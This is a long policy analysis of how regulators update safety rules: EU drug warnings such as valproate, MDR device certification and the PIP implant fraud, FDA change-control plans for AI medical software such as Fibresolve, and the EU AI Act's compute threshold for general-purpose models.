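A quick label change protects patients only if somebody acts on it. In 2014 the EU strengthened its warnings about using valproate, a treatment for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, during pregnancy. About one in ten babies exposed to it in the womb has a physical malformation, and as many as 30 to 40 per cent of exposed young children have developmental problems. Regulators later found that the warnings were still not reaching many women.

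In 2018 the EU went much further, with measures listed in EMA's *Research projects conducted under the remit of the PRAC Impact Strategy* (2024). Women who could become pregnant may take valproate only under a prevention programme, which includes pregnancy tests, effective contraception and a yearly review by a specialist. Each year they go through a form acknowledging the risks. Companies also had to add a boxed warning and a visual reminder on the packaging, and supply guides for doctors and patients.

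In a study for EMA published in 2023, Abtahi and colleagues examined the results using health records from several European countries. Overall use of the drug among women of childbearing age fell modestly in Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, but the number of new users did not clearly fall. Contraception was recorded alongside fewer than a quarter of prescriptions, and some women still became pregnant while taking the drug.

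These figures probably understate compliance. Health records miss some contraception, and for some women with severe epilepsy no other drug works as well. But even with generous allowances for both, there was a large gap between the label's instructions and practice. The measures required busy doctors to arrange tests, reviews and forms every year, which is much harder than reading a new warning about side effects.

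Regulators also learn about such gaps late. *Duration of Time Intervals for Risk Minimization Measure Effectiveness Studies* (Essink, Zomerdijk and colleagues, 2025) examined 98 company studies of whether safety measures had worked. The median time from the request for a study to PRAC's verdict on the results was 52 months. Starting the study took a median of 21 months, and completing it and submitting the report took another 21. PRAC's assessment of the report took only about four months.

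The 52 months may be an underestimate, because Essink and colleagues included only completed studies. They recommend better guidance and earlier submission of study plans, which could shorten the 21 months before a study starts. For now, PRAC can change a label in less than a year and then wait more than four years to learn whether the change worked.

Adding warnings can make a label less useful. Duke and colleagues counted the side effects on thousands of American labels in 2011 and found an average of about 70 per label. A doctor can't keep 70 risks in mind for every drug, so each minor addition makes the serious ones easier to overlook. Regulators who can add warnings easily need to be selective about which ones deserve a doctor's attention.

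### Who pays the regulators

Both agencies get much of their money from the companies they regulate. When the journalist Maryanne Demasi surveyed regulators for the *BMJ* in 2022, industry fees made up 89 per cent of EMA's budget and 65 per cent of the FDA's budget for drugs. EMA charges companies for emergency reviews of their products under Article 107i and Article 20.

The emergency fees are not much of a worry, because companies can't opt out of a review and they pay the fee regardless of what PRAC concludes. Fees for reviewing applications are more worrying because they tend to come with promises about speed. Congress introduced them at the FDA in 1992, along with deadlines for deciding on new drugs, and the agency renegotiates its commitments with industry every five years.

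In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems after approval than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main conclusion. If they are right, rushed approvals leave more work for the system that updates labels.

Fees can also distort an agency's work by paying for only some of it. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend this fee money on monitoring drugs already on sale. When the Vioxx results arrived in 2000, industry was paying for faster approvals but not for the safety staff who would have to deal with those results. Congress loosened the restriction in 2002 and removed the remaining time limits in 2007. Since then the fees have also supported safety monitoring. This is the best argument for them, because without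 them the FDA would need a large and reliable increase in taxpayers' money to do the same work.

The advisers' own interests may matter more than the agency's income. In February 2005 an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 that the painkiller Vioxx could return to the market, though its maker, Merck, never brought it back. Ten of the 32 members had financial ties to makers of this type of painkiller, and nine of those ten voted in favour. Without them the vote would have been 14 to 8 against. This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies often hire leading specialists, who may have believed in the drug anyway. But the panel's conclusion depended on people whose independence patients could reasonably doubt.

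EU law on conflicts of interest is stricter, at least on paper. Members of EMA's committees may not have financial interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect their impartiality, and they must declare their interests every year. National governments appoint most of PRAC's members, and the Commission appoints six independent experts, as well as representatives of patients and health professionals. For centrally authorised medicines, however, PRAC's label changes go for endorsement to the committee that recommended approving the medicine, and its members may be reluctant to conclude that they missed something.

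The evidence of regulatory capture is stronger for approvals and advisory panels than for label changes. A warning rarely ends a product's sales, so companies have less reason to fight it than a ban, and regulators can check the companies' arguments against reports from thousands of doctors and patients. Vioxx shows that agreeing on a warning can take too long when it threatens a best-selling drug and the regulator can only negotiate. Although changing who funded the FDA would not have prevented that delay, a 90-day limit on negotiations might have done so.

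## EU medical device rules: standards, common specifications and private certifiers

In the EU, a new medicine needs authorisation from a public authority before it goes on sale, but a pacemaker doesn't. Its manufacturer pays a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has designated to check products against EU rules. If the notified body finds that the pacemaker meets the requirements, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU.

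The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) covers products from sticking plasters to heart valves, and a separate regulation covers diagnostic tests. The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes. Makers of most products in the lowest class, such as wheelchairs, assess the products themselves, while devices in the other three classes need certification by a notified body. The MDR offers several ways to update technical details without a new law. Even so, Parliament and the Council have amended it three times since 2020, mostly to postpone deadlines, and are now working on a much larger revision.

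### From general duties to a certificate

Annex I of the MDR lists general safety and performance requirements. For example, manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the duty becomes stricter as technology improves, even if nobody edits the annex. The other layers in the table add detail to these broad requirements.

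| Layer | Who writes it | Is it binding? | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I requirements | Parliament and the Council | Yes | A new law, usually a year or more |
| Common specifications | The Commission, with a vote by member states | Yes, with a limited exception | No legal limit |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | No, but following them gives a presumption of compliance | About three years to write, then citation and often a transition period |
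| Guidance | A coordination group of national authorities, chaired by the Commission | No | Months to years, with no fixed procedure |
| Certificate for one device | A notified body | Yes, for that device | At an audit or renewal, with renewal at least every five years |

A manufacturer must follow common specifications unless it can show that another solution is at least as safe and effective. The Commission may write these specifications to fill gaps in the standards or to address a public health concern, and it doesn't have to prove that a device has harmed anyone.

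Harmonised standards arrived late. The European standards bodies turned down the Commission's first request for them in 2020 and accepted a revised one only in 2021. The Commission cited the first five standards that July, two months after the MDR began to apply. Even a finished standard can take years to reach products. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that the Commission gave companies five years to adapt when it adopted a new standard for symbols on devices.

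Guidance is easier to change. Working groups draft most of it with interested parties, according to the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page, and the coordination group then endorses it. This lets manufacturers influence how their duties are interpreted, but the authorities have the final say.

### Coloured lenses and fat-removal machines

Some products carry the same risks as medical devices but have no medical purpose. A coloured contact lens, for example, can damage an eye just as a corrective one can. Lawmakers listed six groups of such products in Annex XVI of the MDR, including coloured lenses, dermal fillers, fat-removal equipment and brain stimulators. The MDR would apply to these products only once the Commission had written common specifications, which manufacturers would have to follow without exception.

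- **April 2017:** Parliament and the Council adopt the MDR, which requires the Commission to finish the specifications by 26 May 2020.
- **April 2020:** They postpone the MDR, including this deadline, by a year because of the pandemic.
- **January 2022:** The Commission publishes a draft for comment.
- **1 December 2022:** It adopts the specifications (Implementing Regulation 2022/2346), 18 months after the later deadline. On the same day it reclassifies some of the equipment (2022/2347).
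- **20 June 2023:** It corrects the transition periods (2023/1194).
- **22 June 2023:** The specifications begin to apply.
- **End of 2028 or 2029:** The transition ends for products already on sale that need a notified body. The later date is for those that need a clinical investigation.

The MDR classifies powered equipment largely by whether it treats or diagnoses patients. A fat-removal machine does neither, so it would have been in the lowest class, and no notified body would have checked it. The Commission closed this loophole through reclassification, moving fat-removal equipment up two classes and putting brain stimulators in the highest.

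The June 2023 correction fixed a mismatch between certification deadlines. Three months earlier, lawmakers had given makers of older medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, but some cosmetic products still faced a 2025 deadline. A tattoo-removal laser might have needed its certificate years before a similar medical laser did.

The Commission took more than five and a half years to adopt the specifications but only about three months to adjust them. As with nanomaterials under REACH, most of the wait came before there was a public draft. The adjustment was much easier because it gave companies more time and required no new technical work. Lawmakers had already decided that these products needed rules, so the evidence threshold doesn't explain the difference.

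### Deadlines that only lawmakers could move

The MDR's biggest problem came from deadlines written into the law. Under Article 120, devices certified under the older, looser rules could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. After that they needed new certificates, with stronger clinical evidence, even if doctors had used them for decades.

There were too few notified bodies to do this work. Each had to apply for designation again under tougher criteria, and governments designated the first one under the MDR only in January 2019. There were about 20 when the MDR began to apply in May 2021 and 36 at the end of 2022. By December 2025 there were 51, plus 19 for diagnostic tests, according to a Commission proposal.

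In October 2022, notified bodies reported receiving 8,120 applications under the MDR and issuing 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by then. A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. By late 2024, notified bodies had received more than 28,000 applications and issued certificates for fewer than half of them.

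Officials first tried the flexible tools. In August 2022 the coordination group published 19 measures to free up capacity, such as more use of remote audits. In December it explained how national authorities could tolerate some devices with expired certificates. The Commission also used a delegated act to make full reassessments of notified bodies less frequent. These steps saved time, but none could change the date in Article 120, so the Commission had to ask Parliament and the Council for a new law.

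They acted quickly, as they did with the other extensions.

| Amending law | Proposed | Adopted | Days | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/561 | 3 April 2020 | 23 April 2020 | 20 | MDR starts a year later |
| 2022/112 | 14 October 2021 | 25 January 2022 | 103 | More time for diagnostic tests |
| 2023/607 | 6 January 2023 | 15 March 2023 | 68 | Older devices may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 |
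| 2024/1860 | 23 January 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 142 | Diagnostic tests get until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 |

All four laws passed in less time than the Commission usually needs just to draft a REACH restriction. Parliament and the Council can evidently act quickly when a change relieves companies and almost nobody opposes it. But these figures slightly understate the time taken, because they count from the formal proposal. By the time health ministers backed urgent action, device makers had spent "an intense year of lobbying", according to Citeline's *Council Of EU Supports Urgent MDR Action By European Commission*.

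Despite the lobbying, the 2023 extension is not a clear case of capture, because hospitals risked losing devices and the extra time came with conditions. A manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. It also could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. Still, the Commission had blamed the crisis partly on manufacturers' poor preparation, and the extension helped those who had put off the work. The ban on significant design changes also gave companies a reason not to improve old devices.

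If the deadlines had been in an annex, the Commission could have moved them sooner, but it could also have postponed them repeatedly with less public debate. It might have been better to tie the deadlines to capacity, for example by starting the countdown only once there were enough notified bodies to handle the expected applications.

### PIP and the certifier that missed a fraud

The EU had tightened the rules for notified bodies largely because of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. About 300,000 women, possibly more, had received PIP implants by the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

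PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It always gave advance notice and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that EU law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, examine devices or check business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

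No one has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone, so the PIP case is an example of weak checking more than of deliberate collusion. The way notified bodies earn money still makes weak checking more likely, because a manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays the fees, and one known for asking difficult questions may lose customers. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested this by posing as the makers of a new hip implant. Their invented implant resembled one that its manufacturer had already recalled, yet a notified body in Slovakia was willing to certify it.

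In September 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least every three years. The recommendation was not binding, but it needed no new law and came more than three years before the MDR. The MDR made these audits compulsory, at least once every five years. Authorities also examined notified bodies more strictly, and the number of notified bodies under the old rules fell from about 80 to fewer than 60.

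These reforms made it harder for manufacturers to shop around for a lenient certifier, but they also contributed to the later shortage. Governments could have limited the damage by designating enough notified bodies under the new criteria before requiring thousands of manufacturers to use them.

### Manufacturers in the standards committees

Device companies also pay many of the experts who write harmonised standards, which notified bodies use to assess the companies' products. Patients' groups and hospitals can take part, but few can afford to send an engineer to meetings for three years.

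A standard on risk management shows how industry's presence on standards committees can matter. The 2007 international version suggested that manufacturers could consider economic practicability when deciding how far to reduce a risk, while EU law required them to reduce risks as far as possible. The 2012 European edition kept the international text but added notes listing where following it would not satisfy EU law, including on this point. A committee with many members from industry had accepted a more lenient test than the law did, and it took outside scrutiny to expose the difference. This doesn't prove that companies shaped the standard to serve their own interests, since engineers in many industries weigh safety against cost.

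The case for relying on manufacturers is still strong. They know how batteries fail and which sterilisation methods damage which plastics, and much of this knowledge comes from products that regulators have never handled. A government that wrote every standard itself would need to hire hundreds of specialists, often from these manufacturers. International standards also spare manufacturers from testing a device differently for each market.

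The Commission can limit industry's influence by refusing to cite a standard or by writing common specifications instead, but only if its officials have enough expertise of their own to recognise a weak standard. Giving the public access to standards also helps limit that influence. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give campaigners free access to four harmonised toy standards, which the public normally had to buy.

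### Open-ended certificates and lighter checks

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed COM(2025) 1023, a broad revision of both device laws. Its evaluation had found that the existing rules made devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost, and that slow designation of notified bodies still limited capacity. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the main changes.

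Certificates, which now last at most five years, would normally have no expiry date. Notified bodies would still review devices periodically and could suspend or withdraw a certificate. They could also agree in advance to some future changes to a device, much as the US regulator already does.

Ending routine renewals is reasonable for a device with a long safety record, because it frees notified bodies to examine newer ones. However, an open-ended certificate is only as good as the checks that continue after it, and the proposal would weaken several of those:

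- Routine audits could take place every two years instead of every year if there were no safety problems, and some could be remote.
- Unannounced audits would no longer be routine. Notified bodies would make them only when they had a specific reason.
- Makers of higher-risk devices would update their safety reports after the first year and then every two years, instead of annually.
- Companies would have 30 days instead of 15 to report less serious incidents. The shorter deadlines for deaths and public health threats would stay the same.

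The change to require prior suspicion for unannounced audits is the hardest to defend, because such audits are a poor way to detect companies that hide violations well. PIP hid its silicone well enough that its notified body saw no reason for a surprise visit.

The Commission would balance this by supervising notified bodies more closely. Teams of national and outside experts would monitor each one at least every two years. The Commission could also set the structure and level of their fees, which would make it harder for them to compete on price. The proposal would let manufacturers discuss an application with their notified body before and after submitting it. This could prevent wasted work, but a notified body that has advised a company on its evidence may find it awkward to reject that evidence later.

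The Commission expects savings of €2 billion to €5 billion a year. It published an evaluation of the current laws and an estimate of the savings, but no full impact assessment. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a full assessment seemed unnecessary because the key features of the system would remain. This reason is weak because authorities use audits and incident reports to find out whether those features work. Member states supported most of the changes but were cautious about their combined effect.

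In May 2026 the Council received the French Senate's *Reasoned opinion* (2026), a national parliament's formal objection that an EU proposal intrudes on national powers. The European Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. That day, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association has a commercial interest in more inspections, and TÜV Rheinland is one of its members, but its warning is consistent with what happened at PIP.

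Member states adopted their position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband responded in *Medizinprodukte* by suggesting limiting lighter, cheaper checks to manufacturers with a proven record of quality, a more targeted way to save money than reducing checks for everyone. The full Parliament plans to vote in early 2027, and the UK government expects the final law in the second quarter of that year.

### Leaving AI requirements to the Commission

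The proposal would also let the Commission change more of the rules itself. It can now use delegated acts to amend some of the MDR's annexes, such as those on technical documentation, but not the safety requirements in Annex I. It has rarely used these powers. It lists three delegated acts under the two device laws, one on identification codes for contact lenses and two on reassessing notified bodies. In June 2026 member states questioned several of the proposed new powers, which would cover definitions and annexes, including requirements, and Council lawyers were examining them.

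These powers may matter most for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, software that helps a doctor find tumours on a scan can count as a high-risk AI system. It must then meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, as well as those of the MDR. The proposal would move the medical device laws to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act's requirements would no longer apply directly to devices. The Commission could instead set AI requirements for devices through delegated and implementing acts under the device laws.

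This would spare manufacturers from meeting two overlapping sets of rules, which is why several member states support it. It would also let the Commission update the requirements without amending the AI Act, whose supporting standards are late. The MDR would still require clinical evidence and, for riskier software, a notified body's approval.

This arrangement leaves a gap until the Commission acts. According to the UK government, products in that section of the list face AI requirements only if those requirements are added to the law for their own sector. Until then, a device maker would have to meet the MDR's general duties but would face no specific rule on, for example, how a doctor should be able to override the software. The Commission took more than five years to write specifications for coloured lenses and similar products, despite a deadline set by lawmakers. It would be safer to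 keep the AI Act's requirements in force for medical devices until the replacements apply.

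## Approving future changes in advance: the FDA's change plans for AI medical devices

A company that sells software for reading medical scans may want to retrain it every few months on new scans, but the regulator has authorised only the version it examined. In the United States, the FDA can now authorise some future versions along with the first, before the company has built them.

American device makers reach the market by one of three main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices need only "510(k)" clearance, for which the company must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the company can ask the FDA to create a new device type through De Novo classification.

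Whichever route it took, the company normally has to apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that improves in small steps can therefore require many applications. The surgeons' society SAGES warned in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that the resulting bottlenecks could keep useful improvements from patients.

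In April 2019, an FDA discussion paper proposed approving planned changes in advance. Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a company needs no new application for a change consistent with an authorised "predetermined change control plan". The section applies to all devices, including those without AI.

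It contains two safeguards. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor product authorised by promising to fix it later. Second, when a company uses a device with a plan as its predicate, it must compare its new device with the version the FDA reviewed. Otherwise, versions that no official had examined could gradually become the standard for the market.

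The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the main change from the 2023 draft was to cover AI in general instead of only machine learning. Setting up this fast procedure took the FDA more than five and a half years, from the discussion paper to the final guidance.

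### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists each change it intends to make, how often, and whether the change will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test.
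- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the company must record the failure and not release it.
- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

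A plan can't cover changes to what the device is for, and the FDA expects most changes to the approved uses to need a new application too. In one of its hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the company finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The company must apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

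In another example, software that analyses skin lesions may run on new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. Using it with a thermal camera, or offering a version for patients to use without a doctor, requires a new application to the FDA.

Even a planned change is not covered by the advance approval if the company departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different method to establish the correct diagnoses in its test data. Selling the changed device would then generally be illegal, and the FDA could seize it or go to court. The agency will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, but suggests that companies limit how far the software can change.

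The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defined in its first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, checks CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result alongside other evidence. The FDA authorised it in 2024 as a new device type.

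According to the FDA database, Imvaria applied on 30 June 2025 to add a change plan and received clearance 130 days later. The clearance documents (FDA, 2025) list three permitted kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and breathing tests. Each new version must perform at least as well as the previous one, judged by the statistical standards used for the original device. The public summary gives no numerical limits.

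Those limits appear in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study of the second version co-written by Imvaria's chief executive. Version 2 combines the original model with a newer type of neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

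| Measure | Limits for a new version | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of IPF patients detected) | Above 30%, and less than 10 points worse than version 1 | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly not flagged) | Above 80%, and less than 10 points worse than version 1 | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

A new version has to stay within these limits after allowing for chance. Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. Version 2 passed because even the worst end of that range is a much smaller loss than 10 points. The study doesn't show that version 2 is better, because it detected only three more patients and raised only three fewer false alarms.

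The 30 per cent floor is stricter in practice than the 10-point margin. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a version would have to detect at least 33 of the 83 patients to show that its sensitivity exceeds 30 per cent, only one fewer than version 1 detected. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which makes it harder for a series of small losses to add up unnoticed.

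The evidence behind the plan is its weaker part. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* records that when the agency first authorised the device, its reviewers disagreed with the main statistical tests in the company's study, which favoured the device, and considered the comparison with human experts substandard. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. The reviewers found a "small probable benefit" with high uncertainty, and required a further study using modern scans after the device went on sale.

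Version 2 passed its tests on the same 300 old scans, but only 137 of them were detailed enough to meet the device's own instructions for use. On those 137, version 2's specificity was 84.5 per cent, with a confidence interval that extends down to 76 per cent. Its true specificity on the kind of scan it is meant for may therefore be below the 80 per cent minimum.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reply that comparing two versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every update. They are right when the aim is to check whether an update has made the software worse. Test cases this good are also scarce, since surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 95 per cent of these patients. But if a new version only matches the old one, all the doubts about the old one still apply. And if a company keeps testing candidates on the same patients, one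 may eventually pass by luck. Once the required study has produced modern scans, it would make sense to test later versions on those.

### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7 per cent) had change plans, including 15 in radiology. The share among all AI devices on the market is probably lower, because the FDA authorised many of them before the 2022 law. The total number of AI devices had passed 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

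A company with a change plan may not use it, or may later want changes that the plan doesn't cover. In July 2025 the FDA cleared the fourth version of MammoScreen, software for reading mammograms, with a change plan. The fifth version still went through a new application, which took 113 days, and the FDA database lists no plan for it. The database doesn't give the reason. These few cases suggest that a plan saves roughly four months of official review per change, plus the work of preparing an application. This is useful for a company that updates often, but small compared with the years that REACH restrictions take.

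Outsiders can't easily check how well the plans work. The company documents each change in its own records and, where appropriate, updates the label. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, tests and performance requirements, but companies may leave out trade secrets. The summaries also often omit basic information about the original tests. Fewer than half of the 168 summaries from 2024 reported patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. Without these details, a doctor can't judge whether retraining has improved the software for patients like their own.

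### Special controls and recognised standards

Each change plan applies to one product, but the FDA also has two ways to update requirements for many products without full rulemaking.

When the FDA creates a new device type through De Novo classification, it can set "special controls", which bind every later device of that type. Fibresolve's competitors, for example, must compare their software with an appropriate clinical control, such as clinicians doing the same task. They must also test it on enough patients from important groups and describe in the label where it may fail. The FDA sets these rules in response to one company's application, without first seeking public comment.

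That gives the first applicant unusual influence, because the FDA writes the controls while reviewing that company's device and data. But Fibresolve's controls don't seem to favour Imvaria, because they require a better comparison with clinicians than Imvaria's own study provided.

Special controls can also make parts of the FDA's guidance binding. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* sets the rules for a device type that appeared in the Federal Register in June 2026. Makers of this software must document their planned changes, specify how they will test them, and assess the risks. The label must include the device's version history and current performance. An FDA presentation suggests that special controls for devices that use generative AI could require a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

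The second tool, under section 514(c) of the same Act, lets the FDA recognise all or part of a consensus standard from an established standards body. A company can then declare that it conforms to the standard instead of submitting all the underlying test data. Anyone may ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and the FDA must answer within 60 days. Following a recognised standard is normally voluntary, as with harmonised standards in the EU.

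The FDA can recognise a new edition of a standard just by updating its list, which is much easier than amending a regulation that incorporates the standard. In February 2024 the agency issued a rule that wrote the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, on quality management, into its binding requirements. The rule took effect two years later, and the FDA would have to amend it to adopt a newer edition.

But a standard may cover only part of what matters. Imvaria tested Fibresolve's software under IEC 62304, an international standard on how developers should build and maintain medical software. Following that standard doesn't show that the software diagnoses lung disease correctly.

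### Proof before the change, monitoring afterwards

Change plans put the burden of proof on the company. It must convince the FDA that the planned changes would leave the device safe and effective, and each new version must then meet the agreed limits in testing before the company releases it. But the FDA doesn't see those test results before the release. If the company later submits another application, it should summarise the changes it has made, but the FDA doesn't intend to reassess them.

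The system therefore depends heavily on the company's internal quality controls. The FDA must refuse a plan for a device that needs premarket approval if those controls don't comply with the rules. If the device needs only clearance, the FDA may refuse for that reason only in certain cases, such as when the failure could seriously endanger health.

The FDA also has to foresee the kind of change, though not every detail. For example, Imvaria's permission to modify the "model architecture" was broad enough to cover a different type of neural network. Such broad permission is reasonable for software with one narrow task, because the same test can measure the result whatever the architecture. It works less well when retraining gives the software a new ability, as in the intensive care example, and that would happen more often with general-purpose frontier models.

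A plan also lets a company update its product without updating the requirements the product must meet. Doctors revised their guidelines for diagnosing IPF in 2022, and the new version would probably let human experts detect more cases than they did in Fibresolve's original study. Imvaria can improve its software under the plan, but the plan doesn't require it to meet a higher standard. The FDA can order new warnings on medicines, but Section 515C gives it no equivalent power.

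Monitoring after sale could reveal such problems, but the requirements for it are loose. Section 515C lets the FDA require a company to give notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan, but doesn't oblige it to. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks companies whether they have a plan to monitor performance in actual use and, if not, why they don't need one. This flexibility may be reasonable, since a tool that measures an organ on a scan may need less monitoring than one that adjusts a ventilator. The FDA has also begun to ask for more, and *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance from 2025 that covers monitoring for "data drift", which occurs when the patients or scans a model is used on no longer resemble its training data.

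Even good monitoring takes time, because someone has to find out whether the software was right. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A company that retrained such a model every few months could release a new version before doctors knew how often the previous one was wrong.

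## The EU AI Act: the compute threshold, the code of practice and delayed standards

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, including writing code, answering medical questions and operating other software. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives their developers broad duties and leaves most of the details to be settled later.

The Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems according to their use, for example in screening job applicants or as a safety component in a lift. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are strictest for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, whose failure or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the main duties of their developers, who must evaluate the models, try to make them misbehave,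 assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not set specific tests or pass marks for these duties.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and there are several ways to change the details behind them.

| Tool | Who acts | Who can block it | Legal effect | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council | Binding; changes which models face the strictest duties | None announced |
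| Designation of a single model | Commission | No political veto; the developer can go to court | Binding on that developer | None announced |
| Annexes XI to XIII, on documentation and designation criteria | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council | Binding | None announced |
| Guidelines | Commission | Nobody | Not binding, but show how the Commission will enforce the Act | Issued in July 2025 |
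| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it; the Commission assesses it | Nobody, but companies can refuse to sign | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show compliance | Published in July 2025 |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Commission, by not citing them | Presumption of compliance | One for high-risk systems; none requested for general-purpose models |
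| Common specifications | Commission, by implementing act | Committee of member states | Presumption of compliance; companies must justify alternatives | None announced |

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by three more, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission holds its powers over the threshold and the three annexes for five years from 1 August 2024. These powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

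### Why the threshold is 10^25

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition keeps up with the technology without amendment, but a company and a regulator could argue for a long time about whether a given model meets it. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations.

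*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate this number. One uses the hardware's speed and running time. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The other uses the size of the model and its training data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. With 15 trillion pieces of text, a model with 400 billion parameters comes to 3.6 × 10^25, well over the threshold, while one with 70 billion comes to 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

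Companies can make this estimate before they start training. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and that it may learn this while still planning the training run. A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a judgement about danger. The makers of titanium dioxide spent years in court over how to interpret one study, and AI developers could easily afford similar litigation.

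The Act doesn't explain why the threshold is 10^25. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold would capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It therefore seems to have been a way to separate the leading models of 2023 from the rest, rather than an estimate of where serious danger begins. That was a reasonable starting point, provided somebody updated it as the leading models changed.

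Counts of the models above the compute threshold vary. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, reported that the database of the research group Epoch AI showed 12 notable models over the threshold in April 2026. Epoch's count in June 2025 was already above 30, so the lower figure probably reflects a narrower selection. Also in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. On any of these counts, the threshold no longer covers only two or three leaders.

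### What training compute misses

Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would have an equally capable successor in 2026 that took 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. The older model would still face the strictest duties, but the presumption would not cover the newer one.

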